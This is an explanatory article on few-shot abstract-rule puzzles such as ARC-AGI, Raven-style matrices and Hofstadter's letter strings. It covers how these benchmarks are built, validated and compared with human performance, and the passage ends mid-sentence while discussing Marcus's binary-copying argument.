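# Inducing abstract rules from a few examples as a test of machine reasoning

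## What an abstract-rule puzzle asks of a solver

An abstract-rule puzzle gives a solver a few worked examples of an unstated rule, which the solver must then apply to a new case. The rule is abstract because it concerns relations, such as *same as*, *inside* or *one more than*, not particular shapes, letters or numbers. Intelligence tests have included such puzzles since the 1930s, and AI researchers began working on them in the 1960s. For most of the time since then, the puzzles were easy for people but hard for machines that learn from data.

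Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, judged that no AI system came close to forming humanlike abstractions. Five years later, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2*, combined OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 with a method for debugging candidate rules. They solved 98.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles on which almost every model had failed in early 2025. Researchers now disagree about what the old failures and the new scores show, and much of the disagreement is about what a solver has to do to get such a puzzle right.

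### Three puzzles

A solver might see two complete rows of made-up syllables, *mo ke mo* and *ri ta ri*, and an unfinished third row, *su pa*. The complete rows share no syllables, but in both, the third syllable repeats the first, so the missing syllable is *su*. Researchers write this pattern as ABA. If the complete rows were *mo ke ke* and *ri ta ta*, the rule would be ABB and the answer would be *pa*.

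An arithmetic puzzle can use rows of three numbers. The row 2, 2, 4 fits both addition and multiplication. The next row, 3, 1, 4, fits addition but not multiplication, since 3 × 1 is 3. The unfinished row 5, 2 therefore ends in 7. Each complete row is a *demonstration*, and the unfinished row is the *test input*.

In a grid puzzle, each demonstration pairs an input picture with its correct output. Below, 0 stands for a black cell, 5 for grey and 3 for green.

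```
Demonstration 1         Demonstration 2         Test input
5 5 0 0    5 5 0 0      5 5 5 0    5 5 5 0      5 5 0 5
5 0 0 5 -> 5 0 0 3      0 0 0 0 -> 0 0 0 0      5 5 0 5 -> ?
0 0 0 5    0 0 0 3      5 5 0 5    5 5 0 3      0 0 0 5
5 0 0 0    3 0 0 0      5 5 0 0    5 5 0 0      5 5 0 0
```

In demonstration 1, a group of three grey cells keeps its colour, while a pair and a single cell turn green. This fits at least two rules: every group except the largest turns green, or every group of fewer than three connected cells does. Only the second also fits demonstration 2, which has groups of four, three and one, because the group of three stays grey. The test input has groups of four, three and two, so only the pair at the bottom left turns green. The last row of the answer is therefore 3 3 0 0, and the other rows stay as they are. The rule comes from *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract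 Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026), a study that gave people 75 puzzles of this sort.

The format comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Its grids range from a single cell to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell is one of ten colours. The solver has to build the whole output grid, including its height and width, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In ARC-AGI-2, the second generation of the corpus, each puzzle has two to five demonstrations and one to three test inputs, and the solver may submit two answers.

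### Finding the rule and using it

The solver works out the rule from the demonstrations in the *induction stage*, then uses it to produce the answer in the *application stage*. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) expresses these stages in symbols. The demonstrations are pairs $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$ that follow a hidden rule $r$, so $y_i = r(x_i)$ for every pair. The solver first forms a guess $\hat r$ from the pairs and then computes $\hat r(x_q)$ for the test input $x_q$.

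Either stage can fail without the other. A solver may grasp that the number rows are sums and still get 5 + 2 wrong. It may also settle on the wrong rule, such as "everything except the largest group turns green", and apply it correctly, producing a wrong grid. Qiu and colleagues give an example from programming in which the hidden rule is that one point is reachable from another in any number of steps, but a candidate program checks for exactly two. The program runs as written, so it has no bug in the ordinary sense, but it implements the wrong rule. One way to separate the stages is to give the solver the rule and ask it only to apply it. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) draws this distinction by defining "rule-given" and "rule-inductive" reasoning as different functions.

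A solver can also go straight from the demonstrations to an answer, without an explicit rule. This is *direct answering*, which the literature calls transduction. *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares it with induction, meaning the whole route through an explicit rule. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes how the two approaches work on grid puzzles. Induction means finding a program that turns each demonstration input into its output, then running that program on the test input. Transduction means predicting the output grid directly, for instance by prompting a language model with the puzzle. A direct answer does not show what happened inside the solver. A network that prints 7 may or may not have computed a sum to get it.

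### How a language model receives a puzzle

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols, and predicts the next one, so an ABA puzzle suits it directly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a version in which the model receives a complete triple and the first two tokens of another, with no separators, and must predict the sixth token. The experimenters draw new random tokens for every prompt.

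Grids need more translation because experimenters commonly write them as lists of rows. The test input above becomes [[5,5,0,5],[5,5,0,5],[0,0,0,5],[5,5,0,0]]. Vertically adjacent cells are then four entries apart, or thirty in a grid thirty cells wide. The model has to recover the columns by position before it can identify a group of connected cells. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, usually stay fixed throughout, so anything it learns about this particular rule comes from the prompt.

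### What pattern matching means

When a model answers correctly, the standard suspicion is that it has only matched patterns, meaning that it relied on similarity to cases it had seen before and not on a rule that holds for any values. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes this as retrieving responses from training on the basis of surface features. But almost any shared property can count as a similarity. The row *su pa su* resembles *mo ke mo* because both have the form ABA, and a solver that responds to that resemblance seems to have the rule.

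Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, complain that behavioural studies use the term "pattern matching" without a precise definition. They define it as generalizing by swapping equivalent fragments of input. Two fragments are equivalent if they have led to the same output whenever the learner saw them in the same context. Suppose a learner that knows no arithmetic has seen three records: 3 and 1 followed by "double" gives 8, 2 and 2 followed by "double" gives 8, and 3 and 1 followed by "times five" gives 20. It can conclude that 2 and 2 followed by "times five" also gives 20, because the two pairs have so far given the same result in the same context. It has no record of 6 and 3, so it cannot swap that pair for another. Chang and colleagues call the set of inputs that such swaps can reach the *coverage* of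 the training data.

They then trained small language models from scratch on two-step tasks of this shape with 50 symbols, filling the underlying tables at random so that no arithmetic regularity could help. A model's accuracy on a new input rose with the number of shared surroundings that supported the necessary swap. Outside coverage, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing, however long the training ran. Since random tables contain nothing else to learn, this result establishes the limit of substitution but is little evidence of what a network does when there is a real rule to find. Chang and colleagues list other ways to generalize, including using a property that holds for all inputs, such as that order doesn't affect a sum.

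The ABA puzzle with random tokens is meant to test this distinction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama3-70B, a model from Meta, completed 95% of ABA and ABB puzzles correctly after two demonstrations, and argues that arbitrary tokens leave the model no token-specific statistics to use. Such tokens do rule out memory for particular words, but probably not pattern matching in Chang and colleagues' sense, because a model trained on a vast amount of text will have seen most ordinary tokens in repeating sequences. A symbol that never occurred in training would make a stricter test, since the model would have no record of anything equivalent to it.

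### Why examples never settle the rule

A finite set of demonstrations never logically determines a single rule. In the number puzzle above, both complete rows end in 4, so "the third number is always 4" fits them as well as addition does. So does "add the two numbers, unless the first is 5, in which case write 0". There are endlessly many such rules that fit the demonstrations but give different answers for the test input.

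The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter built a family of puzzles in which several rules fit the same example. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, replacing the last letter by its successor. But *ijd* follows from the rule "replace the last letter by d", and *abd* follows from "replace the whole string by abd". All three rules fit the example, so people's agreement on *ijl* reflects an existing preference for some rules over others. *Synopsis of the workshop on humor and cognition* (2013), which discusses these answers, attributes the agreement to a common evolutionary history and fairly similar experience.

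Bayes' rule gives that preference a form. Write $X$ for the examples and $h$ for a hypothesis about the rule. Then

$$p(h \mid X) \propto p(X \mid h)\, p(h),$$

where $p(h)$, the prior, is how plausible the hypothesis was before any examples arrived, and $p(X \mid h)$, the likelihood, is how probable these examples are if the hypothesis is true. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, applied this to a game in which a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100. The player sees a few accepted numbers and has to judge which others the program would accept. If the examples are random draws from the accepted set, a hypothesis that covers $|h|$ numbers gives each fitting example a probability of $1/|h|$, and $n$ fitting examples a probability of $1/|h|^n$. Tenenbaum calls the consequence the *size principle*: among hypotheses that fit, smaller ones gain, and they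 gain exponentially with each further example.

Suppose the examples are 2, 8 and 64. "Powers of two", counting from 2, covers six numbers: 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. "Even numbers" covers fifty. Before accounting for prior beliefs, a single example favours the powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and three examples favour them by $(50/6)^3$, or about 579 to 1. A player who initially thought even numbers ten times as likely would still favour the powers of two by roughly 58 to 1.

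The size principle alone cannot determine the preferred rule. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" also fits the three examples and covers only four numbers instead of six, so the principle favors it over the plain powers of two by $(6/4)^3$, or about 3.4 to 1. People don't answer that way, and the theory can explain this only through the prior, which gives such a contrived set almost no weight. The preferred rule is therefore the most specific of the simple ones.

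Tenenbaum's eight subjects behaved much like this. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every other number as certainly in or certainly out, depending on whether it was a power of two. After 16 alone, their ratings were graded, and slightly higher for numbers that seemed similar to 16. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, the ratings fell with distance from the examples. A model that averages over all hypotheses, weighted by their probability, reproduced the three patterns with an R² of 0.91. The R² was 0.74 without the size principle, and 0.47 when the model used only the smallest hypothesis that fit the examples. This makes the contrast between rules and pattern matching less sharp. On Tenenbaum's account, a learner does the same calculation throughout, but appears to use similarity when many hypotheses remain plausible and to follow a rule when one dominates.

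Unlike in the number game, a solver of a transformation puzzle cannot choose between rules by how many cases they cover. Every rule that assigns one output to each input covers the same number. If the first two numbers in a row each run from 1 to 9, addition covers 81 possible rows, and so does "the third number is always 4". The choice among rules that fit the examples therefore depends entirely on the prior. Ma and colleagues take the best rule to be the simplest one that fits, and measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the rule. No procedure can calculate that length in general, so they offer it as a criterion for the best rule rather than a method for finding it.

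Simplicity also depends on the solver's vocabulary. "Groups of fewer than three cells turn green" is a short rule for someone who already has the notions of a connected object and of counting, and a hopelessly long one for a solver that has only coordinates. ARC puzzles assume a stock of such notions, known as *core knowledge*, which people acquire early in life. And brevity sometimes points the wrong way. "Always 4" is arguably simpler than addition. A solver who answers 7 seems to rely on a further expectation, that whoever wrote the puzzle did not print two numbers at the start of each row for nothing. (A third row, 1, 5, 6, would have removed the doubt.)

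So the answer key records the rule the puzzle's author intended, but the demonstrations don't establish that it is the right one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the "correct" answers in the letter-string problem set it examines rest on the intuitions of the researchers who compiled it. People miss intended rules too. Ahn and colleagues found that participants who got a grid puzzle wrong often submitted the same wrong grid, which suggests that they had inferred the same unintended rule.

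### Where the puzzles come from

Raven's Progressive Matrices, which *Creativity in AI* (2024) dates to 1938, is the oldest of the well-known sets of abstract-rule puzzles. A typical item shows a three-by-three grid of figures that change in some regular way along the rows and columns. The last square is blank, and the solver picks the missing figure from a list.

Machine attempts at these puzzles began with ANALOGY, a program that Evans (1964), in *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, wrote for test questions of the form "figure A is to figure B as figure C is to which of these?" Evans typed in the figures by hand as lists of lines and curves. The program worked out which shapes lay inside, above or to the left of which others, and generated rules that turned A into B. It then loosened each rule just enough that it also turned C into one of the answer figures, and chose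 the "strongest" rule, the one that had lost the least detail. Decades later, Tenenbaum expressed this preference for specific rules in terms of probability. Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 questions on a 30-question test where the median school student scored between 17 and 20. That estimate is close to the students' scores, but the program relied on geometric relations that Evans had supplied.

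Mikhail Bongard's 1967 book *Pattern Recognition* set a harder task. Each of its 100 problems shows six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to say what distinguishes the two sides. Mitchell describes a later system, by Depeweg and colleagues, that takes a Bayesian approach to these problems. It gives a candidate rule a likelihood of one if the rule is true of every picture on one side and none on the other, and if the pictures contain the things the rule mentions. Otherwise the likelihood is zero. The prior favours shorter rules. The system's hand-written vocabulary could express only 39 of the problems, and it found fitting rules for 35 of those.

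Hofstadter made Bongard's problems famous in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In the 1980s he developed the letter strings and, with Mitchell, wrote a program called Copycat to solve them. Copycat builds its description of the strings and its mapping between them at the same time, using each to revise the other, whereas ANALOGY finished describing the figures before it looked for a rule. Bongard's problems are awkward to use as a test for machines because the answer is a sentence, and someone has to judge whether it captures the difference. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) gives this poor fit with computer evaluation as a reason researchers proposed newer benchmarks, including ARC. An ARC answer is a grid, which a computer can check cell by cell.

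## How the tests are built and checked

John Raven drew his matrices by hand, which gave psychologists enough puzzles to test people. A neural network may need hundreds of thousands to train on, so AI researchers wrote programs to generate them. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) introduced Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM), with 1.2 million training puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. Zhang and colleagues followed in 2019 with a similar dataset, RAVEN. Researchers who generate puzzles this way know the rule behind each one and can choose which rules appear in the training puzzles. However, the program can leave unintended clues in the puzzles, as happened with RAVEN.

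### Generating a matrix puzzle

PGM's generator starts by sampling an abstract plan of one to four triples. Each triple names a relation, a kind of object (shapes or lines) and an attribute (size, type, colour, number or position). For example, the triple *progression, shape, colour* means the grey level of the shapes rises from panel to panel. The other relations are consistent union, in which the panels of a row draw their elements from a common set, and the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. Under XOR, a shape appears in the third panel if it appears in exactly one of the first two.

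The generator then picks values that obey the plan. It can hold the remaining attributes fixed or vary them at random, as long as the random values don't create another relation. This random variation makes the puzzles much harder. Barrett and colleagues' best network solved 78.3% of the test puzzles without it and 62.6% with it.

RAVEN uses the same attributes for its objects but a different list of rules, which *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) describes. Under the *constant* rule, an attribute keeps its value along a row. Under *progression*, it goes up or down by 1 or 2 at each step. Under *arithmetic*, the third value is the sum or difference of the first two. Under *distribution of three*, every row contains the same three values, shifted by one place from row to row.

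Suppose each panel holds a single object, with its shape, size and shade coded as digits from 0 to 9. The generator draws a rule for each attribute, say distribution of three for shape, constant for size and addition for shade. For shape it draws 3, 6 and 4, and shifts them one place to the left in each new row. For size it draws 5, 2 and 7, one value for each row. For the shades in row 1 it draws a 3. The next value must be between 0 and 6 to keep the sum from exceeding 9, and the generator draws a 4. It shuffles these two values and writes their sum, 7, in the third panel. It repeats the shade steps for the other rows, then deletes the last panel.

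```
Row 1:  (3,5,4)  (6,5,3)  (4,5,7)
Row 2:  (6,2,1)  (4,2,5)  (3,2,6)
Row 3:  (4,7,6)  (3,7,2)     ?
```

The missing panel has shape 6, because row 3 lacks it, size 7, and shade 6 + 2 = 8. The answer is (6,7,8).

### How the wrong options gave the answer away

A matrix puzzle comes with eight options, so the generator also has to produce seven wrong ones. RAVEN's generator made each of them by changing one attribute of the right answer. For the puzzle above, the options might be these:

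```
A (6,4,8)   B (5,7,8)   C (6,7,2)   D (6,7,8)
E (3,7,8)   F (6,7,5)   G (6,1,8)   H (6,7,0)
```

This puzzle can be solved from the answer options alone, without the matrix. Six options have shape 6, six have size 7 and five have shade 8, and only D has all three. A network trained on thousands of such puzzles can learn to pick the most typical option without using the rows.

Hu and colleagues repaired the flaw in 2021 with a version named I-RAVEN, whose options are balanced. One can build such a set by doubling. Start with the right answer and add a copy with a different shape, then copy both with a different size, then copy all four with a different shade:

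```
(6,7,8)   (3,7,8)   (6,2,8)   (3,2,8)
(6,7,5)   (3,7,5)   (6,2,5)   (3,2,5)
```

Every value now occurs four times, so counting no longer favours any option.

Researchers can test for this kind of leak by training a model on the answer options alone and checking whether it beats chance. Barrett and colleagues did this for PGM, and their model scored 22.4%, where chance among eight options is 12.5%. A plain convolutional network given the whole puzzle reached 33.0%, so the options alone could account for about half of its margin over chance.

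I-RAVEN-X makes the arithmetic rule harder to satisfy by luck or from memory. Its rows can have ten panels, so that the last value is the sum of the other nine, and its values can go up to 1,000. Camposampiero and colleagues compared two ordinary language models, GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B, with two reasoning models of early 2025, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. On attributes with an arithmetic rule, the ordinary models' average accuracy fell from 59.3% on the short rows to 4.4% on the long ones, while the reasoning models' average fell from 80.5% to 63.0%.

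The overall scores reflected little of this. Llama-3 70B got 0.4% of the arithmetic attributes right on the hardest version but still solved 74.2% of the puzzles, probably because of the puzzle format. If the generator draws rules with equal probability but never draws an arithmetic rule for shape, nine in sixteen puzzles contain no arithmetic. In most of the others, a solver that gets the remaining attributes right has only two answer options left. A solver that knew every rule except the arithmetic one, and guessed when it needed that rule, would therefore score about 77%.

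### How grid puzzles differ

Grid puzzles offer no answer options to choose from, and even a three-by-three grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. The first public competition, in 2020, allowed three attempts per test input, and current rules allow two. Having more than one attempt gives some protection against ambiguous demonstrations, since a solver that has found two rules that fit can submit an answer for each.

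Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand so that each would follow a different rule, but all of them rely on core knowledge. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, trace this idea to the psychologists Spelke and Kinzler, who proposed that people have innate or very early systems for understanding objects, small quantities, basic geometry, and agents with goals. According to Moskvichev and colleagues, Chollet assumed only the first three. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, also list goal-directedness, and the raters in Ahn and colleagues' study put 9 of their 75 puzzles under that heading, so which systems the puzzles draw on is evidently a matter of judgment. The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world, so a lack of schooling can't explain why a person fails one. A machine has no such early knowledge unless its builders supply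 it or its training data contain it, and the public training puzzles are partly meant to provide examples of it.

ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles and 100 private ones, and in 2024 the organisers added 100 "semi-private" puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private evaluation puzzles. The semi-private puzzles are for testing commercial models, which run on their companies' servers. Testers have to send the puzzles to those servers, which creates some risk of leaks. The organisers use the private puzzles for the final competition scores (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*).

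ARC-AGI-1 turned out to be vulnerable to brute-force search. The program that won the 2020 competition had 142 hand-written grid operations and searched for a sequence of them that reproduced the demonstrations. It solved about a fifth of the private puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49%, mostly by similar searches. Chollet and colleagues regard this as a defect in the test because it rewards computing power over efficient abstraction. They object to how the programs arrived at their answers. A program that reproduces every demonstration and then gets the test input right has found some rule, even if it tried millions of others first.

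The other weakness, which is harder to dispute, is that four competitions used the same 100 private puzzles and returned about 10,000 scores to entrants. Each score reveals very little about the hidden puzzles, but a team that keeps the changes that raise its score will gradually tune its program to those particular puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format and makes the rules more complicated. In one puzzle, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, rescale the coloured objects and fit each one into the hole with its shape. In another, the solver places objects one at a time, and each position depends on the previous one. In others, symbols have a meaning within the puzzle. For instance, rectangles with holes can serve as a key, so that a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. The designers also removed puzzles that a single program could probably solve together,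 and matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy on them differs by at most one percentage point.

In the spring of 2025, ARC-AGI-2 was harder than ARC-AGI-1 for every kind of system, so the lower scores don't show that the new puzzles resist brute-force search in particular. On the semi-private puzzles, the 2020 winner, which used brute-force search, scored 17.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.6% on ARC-AGI-2, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fell from 53.0% to 3.0%.

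Moskvichev and colleagues had a different objection to ARC-AGI-1. A solver that correctly counts objects and compares the totals in one puzzle may understand "more than", or it may have used some peculiarity of that puzzle, and one success isn't enough to tell which. They therefore built ConceptARC around 16 concepts, such as *inside and outside*, *count*, *order* and *same and different*, with ten puzzles for each concept and three test inputs for each puzzle. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only the objects that share a shape. In another, it must keep only lines with the same orientation, and in a third, it must compare the two halves of a grid and copy both if they match. A solver that relies on a trick in one of these puzzles will probably fail the others.

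ConceptARC's puzzles are deliberately easier than ARC-AGI-1's, because a test that almost every system fails can't measure progress. The winner of the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 competition solved 21% of the hidden puzzles there and 52% of ConceptARC's test inputs. People got 91% of those inputs right, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

### Writing the rule as a program

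Handmade puzzles are scarce, and each comes with only a few examples. Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, wrote two programs for each of the 400 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. A *generator* makes new pairs of input and output grids, and a *verifier* computes the correct output for any valid input. The resulting collection, RE-ARC, includes a generated pair only if the verifier produces the same output. Since one function accounts for all the generated examples of a puzzle, they can't contradict one another, as hand-drawn examples can. Hodel lists five puzzles where the original examples contained bugs or the verifier's logic differs slightly from theirs, and six more where the verifier fails on one original example.

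Even a consistent rule may be impossible for any solver to work out. Hodel relaxed every limit that the rule didn't seem to require. For example, if the original grids all had the same size or number of objects, the generator varies that size or number. Hodel wanted most people who had seen only the original examples to be able to solve any new one within three guesses, but says nothing guarantees this.

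Puzzle a85d4709 shows how the widening can go wrong. Its grids are three cells wide, and each row contains one grey cell whose position (left, middle or right) determines the colour of the whole output row. RE-ARC's version allows wider grids, splits each row into three regions and colours the row according to which region contains the differently coloured cell. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) point out that this rule fits the original demonstrations, but that a solver would have little reason to infer it from them.

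The demonstration grids are all three cells wide, and at least three different rules agree on every grid of that width. They give different answers for a row of nine cells with the third one grey. If the rule divides the row into thirds, the grey cell is in the left third, so the row takes the "left" colour. If the rule is that a grey cell in column three means "right", the row takes the "right" colour. If "middle" means "not at either end", the row takes the "middle" colour.

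The generators in *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) produce puzzle examples that stay close to the originals. In one puzzle, three pink boxes lie on a 15-by-15 background, and the output gives each box a green border and fills its holes with yellow. RE-ARC varies the number of boxes, the colours and the grid size, whereas ARC-GEN keeps them the same unless the user asks for a variation. A generator that produced only solid boxes would be easier to write, but its examples would not show that holes must be filled. To guard against such omissions, Moffitt included settings for every puzzle that make the generator reproduce the original examples exactly.

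Moffitt took the solution programs that Li and colleagues had produced for 27% of the training puzzles and ran them on new examples from ARC-GEN and RE-ARC. The programs succeeded on all of ARC-GEN's examples and on 3.7% of RE-ARC's. A low score on RE-ARC may therefore mean only that a solver learned the puzzle as its author presented it. RE-ARC is still useful for training, because variety helps there, and for testing how far a system extends a rule when nobody has told it where the rule stops.

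Lehmann and colleagues' ARC-TGI, which covers half of the training puzzles, adds a check on the demonstrations as a group. According to *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026), ARC-TGI's generators put together the demonstrations and a test pair, and reject any sample that leaves the rule ambiguous. For the puzzle about small groups turning green, such a check could reject a sample in which the largest group is always the only one with three or more cells. But it can catch only the ambiguities that the generator's author thought of.

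These generators make new examples of existing rules. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) instead generate new rules by combining a layout (such as a hollow rectangle surrounded by markers), a selector (the objects inside the rectangle) and an action (recolour them green). The same program produces a puzzle about *above and below* if the selector picks the objects above a reference object. The team reviewed all 1,600 generated puzzles by hand and found that about a hundred (6.2%) had got past the program's constraints despite having inconsistent rules or demonstrations that fit more than one rule. They corrected these puzzles.

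Ma and colleagues tried to replace this kind of review with a mathematical check. In A2RBench, a language model writes each rule as a Python function $f$, along with a second function $g$ meant to undo it. The benchmark keeps a puzzle only if $g(f(x)) = x$ for all its inputs. Addition would fail because 2 + 2 and 3 + 1 both give 4, so no function can recover the pair from the sum. Rules that count objects or delete stray cells fail for the same reason, so the check excludes much of what ARC tests.

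Ma and colleagues prove that a puzzle that passes the check has a unique solution. But the proof takes the rule $f$ as given, and any function assigns one output to each input, whether or not it has an inverse. The check can catch coding errors, but it doesn't establish that the demonstrations lead a solver to $f$.

One rule rearranges a list of $n$ items. It finds the smallest whole number $k$, starting from 2, that has no common factor with $n$, and moves the item at position $i$ to position $i \times k$, wrapping around to the start of the list when it passes the end. For a list of 14 items, $k$ is 3. The rule is reversible, but if every demonstration had 14 items, a solver would reasonably conclude that $k$ is always 3 and would get a list of 15 wrong, because there $k$ is 2.

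### How well people do

How easy grid puzzles are for people depends on who is tested, which puzzles they get and how many tries they have, though researchers often describe the puzzles simply as easy.

| Study | People | Puzzles | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskvichev and colleagues | 415, online | ConceptARC | 91% within three tries |
| LeGris and colleagues | about 780, online | ARC-AGI-1, public training | 76.2% within three tries |
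| LeGris and colleagues | about 950, online | ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | 64.2% within three tries |
| Ahn and colleagues | 40, supervised by video | 75 from ARC-AGI-1 training | 89.5% within three tries |
| Ahn and colleagues | 220, online | the same 75 | 80.1% within three tries |
| Chollet and colleagues | 407, in person | candidates for ARC-AGI-2 | 62% of attempted test inputs |

The largest study of ARC-AGI-1, *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), tested 1,729 people on the 800 public puzzles. Most participants received five random puzzles, and about ten people received each puzzle. On the evaluation set, people solved 47.8% of puzzles on the first try, 60.2% within two tries and 64.2% within three. Models today also get two attempts, so their scores should be compared with the 60.2% figure.

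About a quarter of the people on the evaluation set dropped out early. LeGris and colleagues put the average score within three tries between 55.9% and 68.9%, depending on how the dropouts would have done on the puzzles they skipped. They describe this as what an internet worker typically does at that rate of pay, rather than what people are capable of. Of the 800 puzzles, 790 were each solved by at least one person. A third of the participants on the evaluation set solved every puzzle they tried, and a sixth solved none.

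Two people who checked the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. "Human level" on this test can therefore mean 60%, the average online worker's score, or 98%. In late 2024 a preview version of o3 scored 76% on the semi-private puzzles with its cheaper setting. That is well above the online workers' average and well below both checkers' scores, but the workers, the checkers and o3 were each tested on a different set of puzzles.

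Some human errors also have little to do with finding the rule. About 9% of the wrong answers on the evaluation set were copies of a grid already on the screen, and about a quarter had the wrong height or width. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), which reuses the H-ARC data to study misconceptions, first filters out responses that look like slips, leaving 6,261 distinct wrong grids from 1,387 people. Averages that include the slips probably understate how often people find the rule.

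Ahn and colleagues recorded every click, which allowed them to separate thinking from drawing. In the online group, people waited longer before their first edit on harder puzzles (a correlation of 0.69). Difficulty had no significant relation to grid size, the number of colours or the number of edits the answer required, so the hard part was apparently working out the rule.

Over a session of up to 75 puzzles, people started drawing sooner but became slightly less accurate. This fits the designers' intention that solving one puzzle should not help with the next, although tiredness after two hours could have cancelled out some learning.

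For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues brought volunteers into a conference room and paid them at least $115 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They kept a puzzle for the evaluation sets only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. The widely quoted result that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 follows from this selection rule. It means that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, but it isn't a typical person's score. On average, 75% of attempts at each puzzle succeeded.

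The condition is also fairly loose. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle. If only one person in four is able to solve a certain puzzle and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 10 \times 0.25 \times 0.75^{9} \approx 0.76.$$

So a puzzle that defeats three-quarters of people would get in about three times out of four.

### What makes a test sound

A sound test of rule induction needs rules that solvers can identify from the demonstrations, answers that they can't reach by a shortcut, puzzles that are new to them, and a record of how well people do. It is hard to meet all four requirements at once.

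People's wrong answers are probably the best evidence of whether a rule can be identified from its demonstrations. In one of Ahn and colleagues' puzzles, where the solver has to complete a rotating pattern, 54 people drew the intended grid on the first try, but more drew one of three wrong grids. When so many people independently arrive at the same few alternatives, the demonstrations support those alternatives about as well as the author's rule, and a machine that gives one of those answers has not clearly failed at induction. An extra demonstration would probably rule them out, but the test's author has to collect the wrong answers first, which means showing the puzzle to many people.

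Testing each puzzle on more inputs makes it harder for a solver to pass by using a shortcut. A solver that relies on an accidental regularity may get one input right, but is unlikely to get ten right. ConceptARC-100, which Mondorf and colleagues generated, has ten test inputs for each puzzle, and the best model they tested solved all ten for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Writing that many inputs by hand would take too long, so it is better to generate them with a program. Shortcuts were also a problem in a 2025 programming contest, where people had to write the shortest program for each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle and could have stored the known outputs instead of implementing the rule. Moffitt used ARC-GEN to check every entry against hundreds of new examples.

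New examples of a published rule still test a rule that a model may have seen in training. Beger and colleagues note that the developers of o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained them on the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. This is a legitimate use of a training set, but it makes those puzzles weak evidence of how a model handles something unfamiliar. Beger and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new puzzles by hand, and models that had done well on the old ones did far worse when they had to define, recognise, repair and invert the new rules as well as apply them. The new puzzles had only limited human testing. Two or three members of the team tried each puzzle and kept it if one of them solved it.

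Even a larger group of testers can't fully show whether a puzzle is hard because of its rule or because people lack the knowledge it requires. *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 puzzles based on analogies between distant subjects, borrows ARC-AGI-2's criterion that at least two people must solve each puzzle. Allowing for typing errors, 96% of the puzzles met this criterion, while the average person solved 69%. One of the puzzles that didn't meet it depends on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. Six people tried it, and only the one who knew the law solved it.

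## The view that learning from statistics does not yield rules

The best-known arguments that a system can learn a great deal from examples without acquiring the rule behind them come from François Chollet and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus argues that common neural networks learn in a way that ties their knowledge to the particular inputs in their training data. Chollet's argument is about what a high score can show, and it would apply to any learner.

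### Copying binary numbers

Suppose someone sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and is then asked what goes with 1111. Marcus (2003) reports in *Relations between Variables* that people answer 1111. But every output in the examples ends in 0, so 1110 fits them equally well. A network with one input unit and one output unit for each digit generally answers 1110.

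Marcus chose copying because every new input has its own new output, so a learner can't rely on stored answers. He first used the argument in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998), against psychologists who hoped networks would explain human thought without symbols or variables.

The failure follows from backpropagation, the usual training method, which changes each connection a little after every example to reduce the error. In the simplest case, the output unit for the last digit computes

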